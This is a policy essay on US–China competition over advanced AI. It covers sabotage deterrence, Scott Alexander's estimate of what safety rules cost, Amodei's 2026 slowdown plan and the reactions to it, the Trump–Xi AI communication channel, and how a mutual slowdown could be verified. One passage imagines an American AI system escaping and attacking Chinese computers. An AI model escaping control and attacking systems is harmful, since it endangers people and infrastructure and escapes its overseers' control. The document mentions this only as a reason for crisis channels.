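- Companies and states are trying to protect their AI projects from hackers. If they succeed, a rival can stop them only with missiles, and any use of missiles between nuclear powers could escalate.
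- A government might bomb the wrong data centre because it had misjudged what the machines inside were doing.
- Every important leader has to believe in the threat beforehand. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect anybody to start a war over it.
- Better algorithms will eventually let developers do more with fewer chips, perhaps spread over many sites, so there may be no single target to hit.

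The first problem is awkward for nearly everyone in this debate, because good security stops China from stealing American models and makes a lead more valuable, but also removes the mildest ways of enforcing restraint. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that an ordinary race also risks nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that they can't say which risk is larger.

### How much of a lead do safety rules cost?

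Much of the political argument is about regulation, a smaller question than whether to race at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and estimates how much safety rules would slow the United States. He considers laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers.

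Alexander starts with two nonprofits that test AI models, whose annual budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. Before GPT-6 came out, he expected it to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of likely rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

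He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If rules raise training costs by 2%, an American model could be about 9.8 times as large as the best Chinese one instead of 10 times. He also thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If equal percentage increases in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% difference is worth only three to six days.

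The estimate is rough, and Alexander considers that the true cost could be 10%. A better objection is that the estimate treats delay like a monetary cost. A company can pay for another computer, but if it has to wait two months for test results, it loses two months however rich it is. His figure therefore fits rules about testing and disclosure much better than the limits on speed that Amodei proposed in 2026. It is also of little use for judging rules that affect the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. Alexander thinks such rules could do the United States much more harm, because China's best chance is to put AI to use faster.

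Chip exports matter far more, by Alexander's figures. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Openly selling advanced chips to China could reduce that to about twice as much. Alexander finds it odd that some officials who warn that safety rules will lose the race also want to sell those chips. Nvidia would answer that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but he doubts that China would stop developing its own chips in return.

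Safety rules could even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft, and devices that track chips' locations could expose smugglers. Alexander may be too optimistic about how quickly this would happen. Still, someone who fears China should find it much easier to support these laws than the chip sales.

### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

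In his call for a slowdown, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that developers could take more time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states once companies in democracies had agreed on limits, though he did not insist on this order.

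In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei also wanted the government to prevent smuggling and to keep Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries.

The plan's two parts, slowing American development and controlling chips, depend on each other. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead. Over the next year they slow down and make only six months' worth of progress, while Chinese developers make twelve. The American lead shrinks to one month. If chip controls limit Chinese developers to eight months' worth, the lead is still five months. Slowing down may shrink the lead less than this suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy.

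The plan looks quite different from Beijing, because the chip controls would hurt China immediately while the American slowdown would rest on promises that companies could withdraw. Even if the companies kept their word, China would be agreeing to stay in second place. Its commerce ministry responded within two days and, according to Stan's headline, called the plan a Cold War script. The ministry has an obvious interest in ending chip controls, so it would probably have objected to any essay that supported them. But it also identified a real weakness in the plan, since a country that sees a slowdown as part of an effort to contain it has little reason to join.

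American critics had the opposite complaint. Rendall and colleagues recount that Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would remain so. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. By early November, Reuters reported, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

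The administration supported some of the plan. According to Amodei, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. Officials seem to have been more willing to let outsiders monitor AI development than to slow it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Besides the incident channel, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from the White House fact sheet. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) adds that Chinese state media confirmed the channel and that Xi said AI must develop under human control.

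The name of the dialogue is misleading, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" on the grounds that he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The two governments may therefore spend their meetings on ordinary AI, and the name alone is no evidence that either is planning for machines far more capable than people.

None of these steps limits what either country may train. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, for example, officials could explain that it was an accident before China retaliated. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. These measures mainly reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding and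 do little about the fear that the other side will get superintelligence first.

In early December Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubted such a halt would last and preferred broader measures such as national regulation and chip controls. Anthropic gives up little by supporting a freeze while one remains unlikely, and the chip controls Amodei wants may make China less willing to agree to it.

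### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

Each country would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had and where they were. This is the easiest part, because few factories can make the best chips and large data centres need a lot of electricity. Inspectors could keep a register of chips and check it against the factories' sales, and devices on the chips could report their location.

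Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since a data centre can run existing models for customers or train a new one. An agreement could limit how many calculations a developer used to train a single model. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ calculations and each chip could do 10¹⁵ a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in under 12 days, so a yearly inspection could miss the whole training run. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take more than three years to reach it.

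Better algorithms would weaken such a limit. If researchers found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the calculations, the hidden cluster would need only about four months. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict some of the research, which is much harder to observe. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification could therefore provide years for safety work, but it would not be a permanent solution.

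A slowdown is in some ways harder to check than a complete stop. If all large training runs are illegal, inspectors only have to find one, but if some are legal, inspectors have to measure how large each run is and perhaps how capable the resulting model is, without learning enough to copy it. Embedded evaluators can do this inside a company that invites them, but neither government would readily give a rival's inspectors the same access.

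The two countries would also need to agree on how to respond to violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest starting with severe economic sanctions, and admit there are few concrete proposals for anything stronger. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected to rule the world within a year.

Inspectors would only have to catch a serious violation before the violator benefited from it. The country that is ahead has more time to do this. If American models are seven months ahead, a secret Chinese project would have to go unnoticed for at least that long just to catch up, and the United States could resume its own work in the meantime. A secret American project would extend the lead from its first day. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections of American data centres than the United States needed in China, and even more reason if chip controls were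 tightened.
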